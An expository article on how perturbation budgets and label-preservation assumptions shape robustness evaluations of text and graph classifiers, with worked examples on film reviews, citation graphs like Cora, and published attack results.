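# Perturbation budgets and semantic constraints in robustness evaluation of text and graph classifiers

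## What a robustness claim says about a text or graph classifier

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one class from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or legitimate for an email. A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them, and a graph classifier labels either each node or the whole graph. The standard example of node classification is a citation network, where the nodes are papers, an edge joins two papers if one cites the other, and the label is a research field. Whole-graph classification might assign a single label to a protein. The usual tool is a graph neural network, which computes a description of each node by combining the node's own features (the words in a paper's abstract, say) with those of its neighbours.

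Classifiers with high accuracy on ordinary inputs can fail when someone slightly alters those inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference document from the US standards institute NIST, traces demonstrations against spam filters back to 2004 and against deep image classifiers to 2013. An altered input that causes such a failure is an adversarial example, and a classifier that withstands the alterations is robust. Deciding what counts as a slight alteration is hard for texts and graphs, though fairly easy for images, and a robustness figure can change a great deal depending on that decision.

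### The claim and how researchers measure it

Let f be the classifier and x an input, either a text or a graph. A perturbation is a change to the input, such as swapping a word or adding an edge, and x′ is the input after the change. Whoever designs the test fixes a perturbation set B(x), which holds all the changed versions of x that the test allows. The robustness claim is then:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x)

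In node classification, x is the whole graph and the claim concerns the label of one node. Changes elsewhere in the graph can affect that label because the network's representation of a node depends on its neighbourhood. A budget usually defines the set B(x) by capping how many characters, words or edges may change. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025), for example, uses one cap for the whole graph and another for each node.

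B(x) formally describes what an attacker can do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat it as one part of a threat model, which also states what the attacker wants and knows. They argue that without a threat model, a robustness claim is either unfalsifiable or trivially false.

The word "every" makes this a claim about the worst case, which random testing is poor at finding. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Researchers therefore use an attack, a procedure that searches B(x) for a version that the classifier misclassifies.

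Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly on every member of their perturbation sets. If y is the correct label of x, an input counts towards it when f(x′) = y for all x′ in B(x). Attack success rate is the share of attacked, correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds a misclassified version. If the attack covers every correctly classified input, the two figures are linked:

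accuracy after the attack = accuracy before the attack × (1 − attack success rate)

If an attack succeeds on 25% of the inputs that a classifier with 80% accuracy gets right, the classifier's accuracy under attack is 60%. This is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, because the attack may have missed allowed perturbations that would cause more errors.

Papers define metrics differently, so figures with the same name are not always comparable. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) uses "robust accuracy" for an F1 score, a combination of precision and recall, on perturbed data. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success both per input, where an input counts as broken if any of its altered versions succeeds, and per altered version. If one of an input's ten altered versions succeeds, the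 first figure counts the input as broken, while the second counts one success in ten attempts.

### Changes at test time and changes to the training data

The claim above concerns a classifier that has already been trained. Altering the inputs to such a classifier is an evasion attack, while altering the training data is a poisoning attack. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) write both as a search for a changed graph G′ that maximises the network's error. In evasion, the network's parameters come from training on the clean graph G. In poisoning, the network trains on G′, so its parameters also depend on the attacker's choice, and the f on the two sides of the robustness claim is no longer the same function.

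With film reviews the two are easy to keep apart, because the review under test was not in the training data. In node classification the test nodes often sit in the very graph the network trained on, and researchers can use one set of edge changes for both purposes. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, did this in a comparison that ran to over 453,000 experiments. On the citation network Cora they allowed one change per target node, choosing only targets that the network had classified correctly. Nettack, an early and widely used attack, made a standard graph network misclassify 29.6% of the targets at test time, and 33.5% once the network had retrained on the changed graph. (A fifth of the targets were nodes that the network had only barely got right, so these are not rates for a typical node.)

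The overlap between training and test graphs also lets a classifier satisfy a robustness claim without learning to resist attacks. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that a network which has seen the clean graph can memorize it and use the stored copy in place of any altered graph at test time. Its predictions then stay the same, so it satisfies the claim perfectly for any budget. Gosch and colleagues found that the gains earlier work had credited to training on attacked graphs came mostly from a leak of this sort, in which information about the clean test nodes reached the network during training. They propose keeping the test nodes out of the training graph.

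### The premise of an unchanged label

Nothing in the robustness claim refers to the correct label of x′. The formula compares the classifier's output on x′ with its output on x, and robust accuracy compares it with y, the correct label of x. Both comparisons are sensible only under a further premise, that every member of B(x) has the same correct label as x. If c(x) stands for the correct label, the premise is:

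c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ in B(x)

Carlini and colleagues state explicitly that the usual definition assumes small changes don't alter the true class. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) reports that research on graphs mostly leaves this assumption unstated. Checking it would require the function c, which nobody can access directly.

The premise that a small change preserves the correct label comes from work on images, where it is plausible. A common test changes each number in an image's pixel grid by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the altered image normally looks the same to a person as the original. Since the correct label of a photograph is whatever people see in it, a change they cannot see does not affect the label.

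Even for images, the premise that small changes preserve the label sometimes fails. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that about 10% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, no longer fit their original labels after benchmark attacks. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a picture of a house that both the model and human observers took for a road after a change within the usual limit. Still, pixel values can be changed in small steps, so a tester who finds the limit too generous can lower it until the changes are invisible.

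Text has no such scale. The smallest possible edit is one character, and a reader can see it. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) write in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that "two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable". The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect on meaning. Deleting the word "not" can reverse a review, while a paraphrase that replaces most of the words can leave the verdict unchanged.

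The smallest edit to a graph is one edge, and people may well not notice an extra edge among thousands. But they also can't tell a node's class by looking at a large graph, so failing to notice the edge is no evidence that the class stayed the same. With photographs, people could infer from an invisible edit that the label was unchanged, because they can judge both the edit and the label by looking.

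One can try to choose B(x) so that the premise holds by definition. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) lets each field define its own distance between inputs, which is small when two inputs are equivalent. For whole-graph classification, it treats two graphs as equivalent if they differ only in how their nodes are numbered. Renumbering a protein's graph doesn't change the protein, so its label stays the same. On one protein dataset, the attack cut accuracy from 65.4% to 30.1%. This drop is surprising because most graph networks ignore node numbering by design. The paper describes the change as a permutation of the rows of the adjacency matrix, the table that records which nodes are linked. Renumbering permutes the columns in the same way, and permuting only the rows generally produces a different graph. If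 the attack permuted only the rows, some of its successes fall outside B(x).

### A film review and a five-node graph

Suppose a robustness test allows one word in the positive review "a gripping film from start to finish" to be replaced by another from a list of related words, and the list for "gripping" contains "absorbing", "enthralling" and "tiresome". A classifier that labels the first two versions positive and the third negative is correct on all three. But the test records the third as a successful attack, because its label differs from the original review's. To pass the test, the classifier would have to mislabel the "tiresome" version as positive.

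Published attacks have produced such cases. In an example from Morris and colleagues, the attack TextFooler changed a description of a film from "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, which is hard to call an error because the new wording also reads as negative.

If we shrink the list to "absorbing" and "enthralling", the premise holds, the classifier passes, and the robustness claim is true. Then a user types "a grippng film from start to finish", and the classifier outputs negative, although any reader understands the phrase. The claim is still true because it did not cover typing errors, but it is of little use to anyone whose users make them.

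The graph version has five papers. A is linked to B, B to C, and D to E. B and C are biology papers, D and E are physics papers, and the task is to classify A. In this example, A's correct field is the field of most of its neighbours. If the neighbours are tied or A has none, its abstract decides, and the abstract is about biology. A's only neighbour is currently B, so A is a biology paper.

If the test allows up to two edge changes anywhere, B(x) contains 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 graphs, including the original, because five nodes make ten possible pairs. In three of these graphs, the correct field of A is physics. The attacker can produce them by replacing A's link to B with a link to D, replacing it with a link to E, or keeping it and adding links to both D and E. A classifier that follows the stipulated rule exactly is right on all 56 graphs but still fails the robustness claim, because the claim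 requires the same output on every graph in B(x) and the output changes on these three. An attack searches for exactly those graphs.

The same set is also too small, because it leaves out graphs with new nodes. Suppose someone publishes a sixth paper, on physics, that cites A. The neighbours are now tied, so the abstract determines the label, and A is still a biology paper. A classifier that gives too much weight to the new neighbour outputs physics, and this time it is wrong. The test cannot reveal this error because no graph in B(x) has six nodes. Yet publishing a new paper is much easier than rewriting the citations in old ones. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) makes the general point that many attacks assume the freedom to rewrite arbitrary edges, which real attackers may lack.

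Recent measurements suggest that label changes of this kind have a large effect on measured attack success. Lan and colleagues altered 1,332 inputs to decision models, which pick an option for tasks such as filtering spam or choosing a relevant passage. They then gave the altered inputs to two language models that had not seen the reference answer, and counted a successful attack only if both still gave that answer. On Jev, the model they had built the attacks against, the success rate fell from 69.7% to 36.6%. On one passage-selection task, it fell from 98.0% to 20.4%. The check also discards altered texts whose labels are intact but which confuse one of the two language models, so the lower figures may understate the real failures.

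The check also changed which models looked weak. Lan and colleagues tried the same altered inputs on five further models:

| Model | Attack success before the check | Attack success after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid D1 | 51.9% | 19.5% |
| KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| AutoTrust | 48.8% | 12.5% |
| OpenJEV | 45.4% | 12.8% |
| Bosun | 38.9% | 22.5% |

Bosun looks like the most robust of the five before the check and the least robust after it.

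### Why a failed attack is weaker than a proof

An attack disproves the robustness claim for x if it finds an x′ in B(x) with f(x′) ≠ f(x). If it finds none, the claim may be true, or the search may have missed a counterexample. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore treat attacks as giving an upper bound on robustness, while certificates, which are proofs that the output stays the same on all of B(x), typically give a lower bound. They adapted attacks to seven published defences for graph networks and found that all seven were less robust than reported, and some were worse than a network with no defence.

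For short texts and small budgets, an evaluator can check every member of B(x) and see how much an attack missed. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) did this for sentences from film reviews with up to three typing errors, each replacing a character with a neighbour on the keyboard. A classifier trained to resist an attack called HotFlip had an accuracy of 79.0% on clean sentences and 74.9% under HotFlip, an attack success rate of about 5%. Accuracy was 25.8% when a sentence counted as correct only if the classifier got every allowed version right. About two thirds of the correctly classified sentences therefore had a version that the classifier got wrong, and HotFlip failed to find one for most of them. One missed change, possibly on a differently trained model, was from "seen" to "sern".

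The gap was far smaller for synonym swaps, with accuracy of 76.8% under attack and 74.6% on a full check. The number of possible changes probably explains much of the difference. The largest set of synonym swaps for any sentence had 5,136 members, while the largest set of typing errors had 1,436,026. The training also matters, because the classifier was trained on altered sentences found by HotFlip, the same search later used to test it.

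Full checks soon become impossible as texts and budgets grow, so most evaluations have to rely on attacks. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing an attack by planting a known adversarial example in a modified copy of the classifier and seeing whether the attack finds it. An attack that misses the planted example is too weak to support a claim of robustness. Finding it is only a minimum requirement, since the attack may still miss other adversarial examples.

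A proof of robustness removes the doubt about whether a search missed a successful attack, but, like an attack, it relies on the assumption that the perturbations leave the correct label unchanged. In the five-paper graph, the correct label for A is not biology on three of the 56 graphs, so a proof that a classifier labels A as biology on all 56 also proves that it is wrong on those three.

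## How a budget limits changes to words and edges

A perturbation budget is hard to interpret without knowing what it counts. A budget of three could mean three changed words, three changed characters or three changed edges, which allow very different inputs. Raising a budget can only add inputs to B(x), so robust accuracy stays the same or falls as the budget grows. A classifier with 60% robust accuracy under a large budget may therefore be better than one with 70% under a small budget.

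### Counting changes to a text

The simplest measure is Hamming distance over words, the number of positions at which two texts of the same length have different words. "This film is worth seeing" and "this movie is worth seeing" have a distance of one. The measure handles only substitutions, because inserting or deleting a word changes the text's length.

Levenshtein distance over characters is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. This measure suits typing errors. The misspelling "grippng" is one deletion away from "gripping", while replacing "film" with "movie" takes five edits. A budget of two characters therefore allows many typos but very few synonyms.

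A tester can also cap the percentage of words changed, which is the Hamming distance divided by the number of words in the text. A fixed candidate list limits which replacements each word may take, for example to its 50 closest synonyms. The list alone would let an attacker change every word, so the tester still needs a cap.

Text length matters a great deal here. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, tested an attack of that name, which swaps words for synonyms, on four collections of texts. They set no fixed cap on changed words, but the attack tries to keep the changes few. The last column below shows how much it changed on average when it fooled BERT, a widely used language model, under the tightest limit on queries to the classifier. (The word counts there are the average percentage times the average length, so they are approximate.)

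| Texts | Average length in words | Three words as a share of the text | A 15% cap in words | Average change by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR film reviews | 20 | 15% | 3 | 14.03%, about 3 words |
| AG news items | 43 | 7% | 6 | 14.30%, about 6 words |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 2% | 22 | 8.15%, about 12 words |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 1.4% | 32 | 4.21%, about 9 words |

A cap of three words would probably rule out most of the successful attacks on IMDB reviews, while a 15% cap would allow more than three times as many changes as the attack needed there. Both caps affect short and long reviews differently. A long review tends to repeat its verdict, so three swaps seldom reverse it, but the 32 swaps allowed by a 15% cap could replace every word of praise in it.

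An attack's success rate can also mislead when it is reported without how much text the attack changed. On the MR reviews, Guo and colleagues started five attacks from the same randomly altered texts, and all five had a success rate of 90.66%. The average share of words changed ranged from 14.03% for their own attack to 30.95%, or about six words in a 20-word sentence, for an older attack called HLA.

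### One "not" costs as little as a synonym

In the earlier example, "this film is worth seeing", inserting "not" before "worth" reverses the verdict. If the tester counts an inserted word like a replaced one, this is one change, the same as swapping "film" for "movie". If the tester counts character edits instead, the reversal is the smaller change, because inserting "not" and a space takes four edits and replacing "film" with "movie" takes five.

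Allowing only substitutions blocks the insertion, but a single substitution can still reverse a sentence's meaning. In "this film is now worth seeing", replacing "now" with "not" changes one word and one character, the minimum on either measure. Leaving "not" off the list of candidate replacements for "now" would exclude this swap, but then the list alone preserves the meaning. Lowering the budget would exclude the swap only by forbidding every edit. When researchers asked people to label attacked texts, the number of changed words did not predict whether the label had changed.

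### How many versions a text budget allows

Suppose a text has n words, the attacker may change up to b of them, and each word has m candidates. The number of versions, including the original, is:

|B(x)| = Σ C(n, k) × mᵏ, for k from 0 to b

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k words to change, and mᵏ is the number of ways to fill those k places. For a sentence of 20 words with up to three changes and 50 candidates per word, this gives:

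1 + 20 × 50 + 190 × 2,500 + 1,140 × 125,000 = 142,976,001

More than 99% of these 143 million versions have exactly three changed words, so going from a budget of two to a budget of three multiplies the set by about 300. A computer that classifies a thousand versions a second would need 40 hours to check them all, for one sentence. (Huang and colleagues could check every synonym swap because their largest set had only 5,136 members.)

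The length of the candidate list deserves as much attention as the cap on changed words, because both determine how many versions of a text are allowed. If up to three words can change in a 20-word sentence, ten candidates per word give 1,159,201 versions, including the original, while fifty give 142,976,001, more than 120 times as many. Readers can't tell how large the perturbation set was if a paper reports "up to three changed words" but omits the size of its candidate lists.

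Longer texts have far more possible versions. A 215-word review with the same limits has about 204 billion, which would take six and a half years to check at the same speed. If the cap is 15% of the words instead, the attacker may change up to 32 of them, and the number of versions exceeds 10⁹².

An attack tests almost none of the versions that a perturbation budget allows. Guo and colleagues let their attacks query the classifier 50, 100 or 150 times per MR review, and 150 queries would cover only about one in a million of the versions in the 20-word example. A query budget, which limits how many versions an attacker may test, must therefore be distinguished from a perturbation budget, which determines which versions are allowed.

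### Counting changes to a graph

The usual unit for graphs is the edge flip, which adds an edge where there was none or removes one that was there. A global budget caps the flips in the whole graph, and a local budget caps the flips at each node. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, write the two limits like this:

|E′ \ E| + |E \ E′| ≤ B

|E′ᵥ \ Eᵥ| + |E \ E′|ᵥ ≤ bᵥ for every node v

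E is the original set of edges and E′ the new one. The first term in each line counts added edges and the second counts removed ones. The subscript v restricts the count to edges at node v. In an undirected graph, adding or removing an edge counts toward the local budget of both nodes it connects.

In a directed graph, "edges at v" could mean those that leave v or those that arrive. Bojchevski and Günnemann count the edges that leave, while Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, count those that arrive. The choice follows from the models, since each paper counts the edges through which v receives information in its own network. However, this means that a local budget of two is a different limit in each paper.

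Both papers also let the tester specify a set of fragile edges, the only pairs of nodes the attacker can flip. This set plays roughly the same role as the candidate list for a text, and it can shrink B(x) just as drastically. For example, if only existing edges are fragile, the attacker can delete edges but not add them.

Changes to node features and the injection of new nodes also need their own limits. If the features are yes-or-no entries, such as whether a word occurs in a paper's abstract, the budget can count how many entries change. For numerical features, Liu and colleagues set a lower and an upper bound for each. In node injection, the attacker adds new nodes and chooses their features and edges. The budget limits the number of new nodes and the number of edges each may have. A cap on edge flips between existing nodes doesn't cover injected nodes, such as the sixth paper that cites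 A in the five-paper graph.

### What 5% of the edges means on Cora

Global budgets are often a percentage of the graph's edges, and even a small percentage can allow large changes to individual nodes. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch and colleagues report that the citation network Cora has 5,278 edges, so a 5% budget allows 263 edge flips. Cora has 2,708 nodes, and each edge connects two of them, so the average node has 2 × 5,278 / 2,708 ≈ 3.9 neighbours. The attacker can therefore remove every neighbour from 263 / 3.9 ≈ 67 average nodes. Replacing those neighbours with the same number of new ones takes twice as many flips per node, so the budget then covers about 33 nodes. The attacker can also use all 263 flips on a single node.

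(Published edge counts for Cora differ. Liu and colleagues list 5,429, probably because that figure counts two papers that cite each other twice. The 5% budget would then be 271.)

Gosch and colleagues make the same complaint about global budgets in their paper on adversarial training. They write that attackers in earlier work could often change at least 100 times as many edges as the average node has. Their example is Cora-ML, a related citation network, where they put 5% of the edges at 798 changes and the average degree (the number of neighbours per node) at 5.68. The 798 seems to count each edge twice. If it were 5% of the distinct edges, there would be 15,960 edges, and an average degree of 5.68 would require about 5,600 nodes, but Bojchevski and Günnemann list 2,995 for Cora-ML. Halving 798 gives 399 distinct edges, which is still about 70 times the average degree, so the complaint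 holds.

*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) proves which plan is best for an attacker with a global budget, assuming that the more confidently the network classifies a node, the more edge flips it takes to make the network misclassify it. The attacker starts with the node that is correctly classified least confidently, changes its edges until the network gets it wrong, then moves on to the next, until the budget runs out. The resulting drop in accuracy mostly reflects the weakest nodes in the graph and gives little information about how many flips a typical node can withstand.

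The reasons for a global budget also vary. For Bojchevski and Günnemann, it represents the effort of changing edges. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019), which attacks the training graph, imposes one to keep the changes from being discovered. Neither reason concerns whether the nodes keep their correct labels.

A global budget also makes the perturbation set very large. Two flips anywhere in Cora produce about 6.7 trillion different graphs. Restricting both flips to the edges of one chosen node leaves about 3.7 million. With 263 flips anywhere, the number of graphs has about 1,200 digits.

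### Budgets for each node

A local budget limits how many edges the attacker can change at each node. If the budget is two for every node, a node with four neighbours keeps at least two of them, but a node with one or two neighbours can lose them all. Gosch and colleagues point out that most nodes in real graphs have few neighbours.

This suggests tying the budget to the node's degree. Bojchevski and Günnemann use max(d − 11 + s, 0), where d is the degree and s is an attack strength that they vary. At s = 10, a node may lose or gain one edge fewer than it has neighbours. Gosch and colleagues test budgets from one flip up to the degree plus two. Both rules are relative to degree, but they treat small neighbourhoods very differently:

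| Neighbours of the node | Fixed budget of two | Degree minus one | Degree plus two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 20 | 2 | 19 | 22 |

Under the last rule, an attacker has four flips for a paper with two neighbours, enough to delete both links and add two links to papers from another field. The paper still has two neighbours, but both are new. If its field depends on the papers it is linked to, there is no reason to expect the old label to be correct. On synthetic graphs, Gosch and colleagues found that changes within such budgets often alter a node's most likely class.

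Having more neighbours does not make a node safer under this rule. For any degree d, an attacker with d + 2 flips can delete all d links and add links to two new neighbours. A budget of d − 1 flips prevents this because at least one original link always remains.

Bojchevski and Günnemann justify a degree-relative budget by noting that nodes with more neighbours tend to be more robust, meaning that the classifier is harder to fool on them. This would be a good reason if the aim were to make the test equally demanding for all nodes, but it does not ensure that 19 changes to a 20-neighbour node leave its correct class unchanged.

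Local and global limits can also apply together, and in their experiments adding a global budget to the local ones increased the number of nodes that were provably robust. With local budgets alone, they can efficiently compute an exact answer for their type of network. Adding the global budget makes the problem NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known, so they compute a bound instead. Gosch and colleagues later built an attack on many nodes at once that respects both kinds of limit, which they say no earlier attack of that kind could do.

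### Reporting the smallest change that works

An evaluator can measure how many changes it takes to alter each prediction instead of fixing a budget. In *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023) define the robustness ρ(v) of a node v as the smallest number of edge flips at v after which the network misclassifies it. They object that any fixed budget is wrong for most nodes, because the attack fails if the budget is too small, showing only that the node needs more changes, and the attacker makes unnecessary, easier-to-spot changes if it is too large.

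The attack alternates between two steps. It first searches for the most damaging flips within the current budget. It then lowers the budget if those flips fool the network and raises it if they don't. Repeating these steps brings the search close to the point where the prediction just changes.

On 250 randomly chosen Cora nodes, the attack fooled a standard graph network every time with 330 flips in total, or 1.3 per node. If some nodes were already misclassified, they needed no flips and the average for the rest is higher. On Polblogs, a much denser network of political blogs, the attack needed 1,961 flips for 250 nodes, or 7.8 each. A budget of five flips per node would be generous on Cora but too small for many nodes on Polblogs.

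At the Cora average of 1.3 flips per node, a global budget of 263 flips is enough to misclassify about 200 nodes, or 7% of the graph. An attacker who targets the nodes that need the fewest flips can misclassify more.

Minimum changes contain more information than a result at one budget. If nodes that the network gets wrong from the start have ρ(v) = 0, then:

robust accuracy at a local budget of b flips = share of nodes with ρ(v) > b

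Suppose the minimum number of edge flips needed to misclassify each of four nodes is 1, 1, 2 and 6. Robust accuracy is 50% at a budget of one flip, 25% at budgets of two to five, and zero at six or more. A paper that tested only a budget of five would report 25%, and readers could not tell that a single flip was enough to misclassify two of the nodes.

These minimums come from a search, so the true ones may be lower. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the main part of their search with a simpler method that picks one flip at a time, the total on Cora rose from 330 to 385. The network was the same in both runs, so the increase came from the weaker search.

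The results give some support to degree-relative budgets, since nodes with more neighbours generally needed more edge flips before they were misclassified. But the number needed varied so widely that no simple function of degree would have fitted every node, and many were misclassified after fewer flips than half their number of neighbours.

Text attacks often look for small changes. Guo and colleagues' attack, for example, first fools the classifier, then restores original words as long as the classifier remains wrong. The percentages of changed words they report are therefore rough estimates of the smallest change that fools the classifier, averaged over successful attacks only.

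A classifier with a higher minimum isn't always better. In the five-paper graph, two flips are enough to make A a physics paper, so a classifier that keeps calling A a biology paper until the fifth flip is worse than one that switches at the second, even though its ρ is higher.

### How recent papers choose their budgets

On Cora alone, recent budgets range from one change per target node, in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, to 40% of all edges. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025) use the larger budget in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, where they study how a network's starting weights affect its robustness and test budgets from 10% to 40%. Cora has 5,278 edges, so a 40% budget allows 2,111 flips, enough to remove every edge from about 540 nodes of average degree, a fifth of the graph's nodes. They say that an altered graph should not be semantically far from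 the original and rely on the budget to keep it close, but it is hard to see how a budget near 40% could do so. When they introduce this range, they give no reason for it.

Ennadir and colleagues also use a different budget in their theory than in their experiments. In the theory, they measure the change to the adjacency matrix by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, though they mention that other norms are possible. One flip has a norm of 1, as do a thousand flips that have no node in common, while four flips at the same node have a norm of 2. The spectral norm budget therefore mainly limits how many changes are made around any one node, which the experiments' budget, a percentage of edges, does not limit.

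Guo and colleagues explain their budgets, which limit the number of queries. They scaled them to the average number of queries that the older attack TextFooler needed, which was 110 for the MR reviews and 733 for IMDB. This is a sensible limit on the search, because queries cost money and many similar inputs can expose an attacker. The amount of changed text has no fixed limit, but the score that guides the attack favors changing fewer words. Reducing the share of changed words has a weight of 0.50 in that score, similarity of meaning has 0.25, and two measures of fluency share the rest. The authors tuned these weights by experiment.

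Liu and colleagues avoid having to defend a single value by testing several. They allowed 1, 2, 5, 10 or 50 edge deletions on Cora and computed exactly how many of the 2,708 nodes were robust to each:

| Deletions allowed | Robust nodes | Share of all nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,544 | 93.9% |
| 2 | 2,404 | 88.8% |
| 5 | 2,259 | 83.4% |
| 10 | 2,251 | 83.1% |
| 50 | 2,251 | 83.1% |

The curve is nearly flat after five deletions, most likely because the attacker runs out of edges worth deleting. A budget of 50 deletions is barely harder to withstand than a budget of five, so the last row alone could give the false impression that the network withstands very heavy attacks. The shares of robust nodes are also inflated because, to match an older tool, this comparison checked only whether one particular rival class could overtake the predicted class, and each node in Cora has six rival classes.

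Liu and colleagues tested a narrower range of edge additions than the budget alone would allow. To keep the computation manageable on the node-classification datasets, they limited the attacker to one randomly chosen missing edge per node. Even with a global budget of ten additions, no node could gain more than one incoming edge.

The best-founded limit in these papers applies to the length of a username, a feature in a dataset of Amazon users where the task is to detect fraud. Liu and colleagues let the attacker change only this length, between 1 and 10, reasoning that a username is easy to manipulate in practice. One of their networks changed its prediction for 29.1% of the tested users. Changing the length of a username doesn't change whether the user is fraudulent, so the limit allows only changes that an attacker can make and that leave the correct label the same.

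## Same meaning, same label and unnoticed change

For the username test, it is enough that the changes leave the correct label alone. Papers on text usually ask for more. They want the changed text to mean the same as the original, to have the same correct label and to escape a reader's notice, and they often treat this as one requirement. But a text can meet any one of these demands and fail the other two:

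| Task | Original | Changed text | Same meaning | Same label | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern or Early Modern English | "Why did you leave?" | "Wherefore did you leave?" | yes | no | no |
| Positive or negative review | "a gripping film from start to finish" | "a gripping motorbike from start to finish" | no | yes | no |
| Positive or negative review | "this film is now worth seeing" | "this film is not worth seeing" | no | no | yes |

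The "wherefore" case comes from Morris and colleagues, who imagine a classifier that sorts passages by the period of their English. "Wherefore" is an old synonym of "why", so swapping it in keeps the meaning but changes the correct label from Modern to Early Modern. The word would also stand out in a present-day text. The motorbike sentence is still praise, but no longer for a film, and a reader would notice something wrong with it. The last sentence looks like an ordinary review.

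Preserving a text's meaning guarantees the same label only if the label depends only on that meaning. If m(x) is the meaning of x and c(x) = g(m(x)) for some rule g, then m(x′) = m(x) implies c(x′) = c(x). Sentiment labels come close to meeting this condition, but a label for the period a text's English comes from depends on the wording. In almost every task, texts with very different meanings share a label, so the same label does not imply the same meaning.

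"Unnoticed" is also ambiguous. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) separates indistinguishable changes, which people cannot detect even by comparison with the original, from non-suspicious inputs, which only have to look genuine. "This film is not worth seeing" is non-suspicious, but anyone who compares it with the original can see the difference. Text seldom allows indistinguishable changes. *Bad Characters* is an exception because it changes how a computer encodes a text without changing what appears on the screen, for example by using invisible characters. For someone reading the screen, all three requirements then hold, as they do for photographs.

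Many definitions mix these ideas. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) requires attacks to be imperceptible, but the recent measures it lists for enforcing this requirement estimate how much the meaning changes. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses "imperceptibility" for both similar appearance and similar meaning. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) first requires the correct output to stay the same, then asks for changes that are unperceivable, grammatical and meaning-preserving.

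Confusing these properties matters because a check for one can let through texts that lack another. Some attacks choose replacement words with a masked language model, which predicts what fits in a gap. Both "good" and "bad" fit in "this film was ___", so a replacement can fit and still change the meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) suggests that this is one reason human judges found that only 7% of the BeamAttack samples they checked kept their meaning.

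### Four constraints, or validity and naturalness

Morris and colleagues count an attack as successful if it fools the model and the changed text satisfies every constraint the tester has chosen. They sort constraints into four kinds and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What it demands | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "summer's" becomes "winter's" |
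| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "compare" becomes "compares" |
| Overlap | Few characters differ | "summer's" becomes "5umm3r's", with other words garbled too |
| Non-suspicion | The text appears unmodified | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

The overlap constraint in Morris and colleagues' list is a perturbation budget. The list has no separate requirement that the correct label stay the same. Morris and colleagues treat the semantics constraint as the usual way to preserve the label, but they give "wherefore" as an example where this fails.

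Whether a text looks suspicious depends on where it appears. A sentence that passes in a young child's homework might look odd in an academic paper. But in *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), annotators who knew academic writing did no better than chance at spotting papers altered by BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to swap words.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, use two broader concepts, validity and naturalness. A changed text is valid if people still see the property that matters for the task, which in classification is the label. It is natural if people believe a human wrote it. For example, hate speech that no longer reads as hateful is invalid, and a phishing email with clumsy vocabulary is unnatural.

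Validity in this sense covers what the four constraints leave out, because it directly rules out "wherefore". Dyrmishi and colleagues list preserved meaning under naturalness, hypothesizing that texts with a heavily altered meaning look more suspicious. That placement is odd, because readers who never see the original can't tell that its meaning has changed. They would find "this film is not worth seeing" perfectly natural.

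The word "validity" has a second definition in this literature. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, use it to mean that the attacker's message survives. If an attack turns an advert for pills into one for watches, the text is valid for Dyrmishi and colleagues because it is still spam, but invalid for Chen and colleagues because the pill seller's message is gone. The difference is easy to miss because Dyrmishi and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues for their own definition.

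### Why anyone would require these things

A test without the label requirement counts correct answers as errors, as in the "tiresome" review. Whether the meaning must also stay the same depends on the task. In machine translation, the main example in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence to Sequence Models* (2019), almost any change of meaning should change the output, so a tester has to preserve the meaning. In a two-label task, most changes of meaning do not change the correct label.

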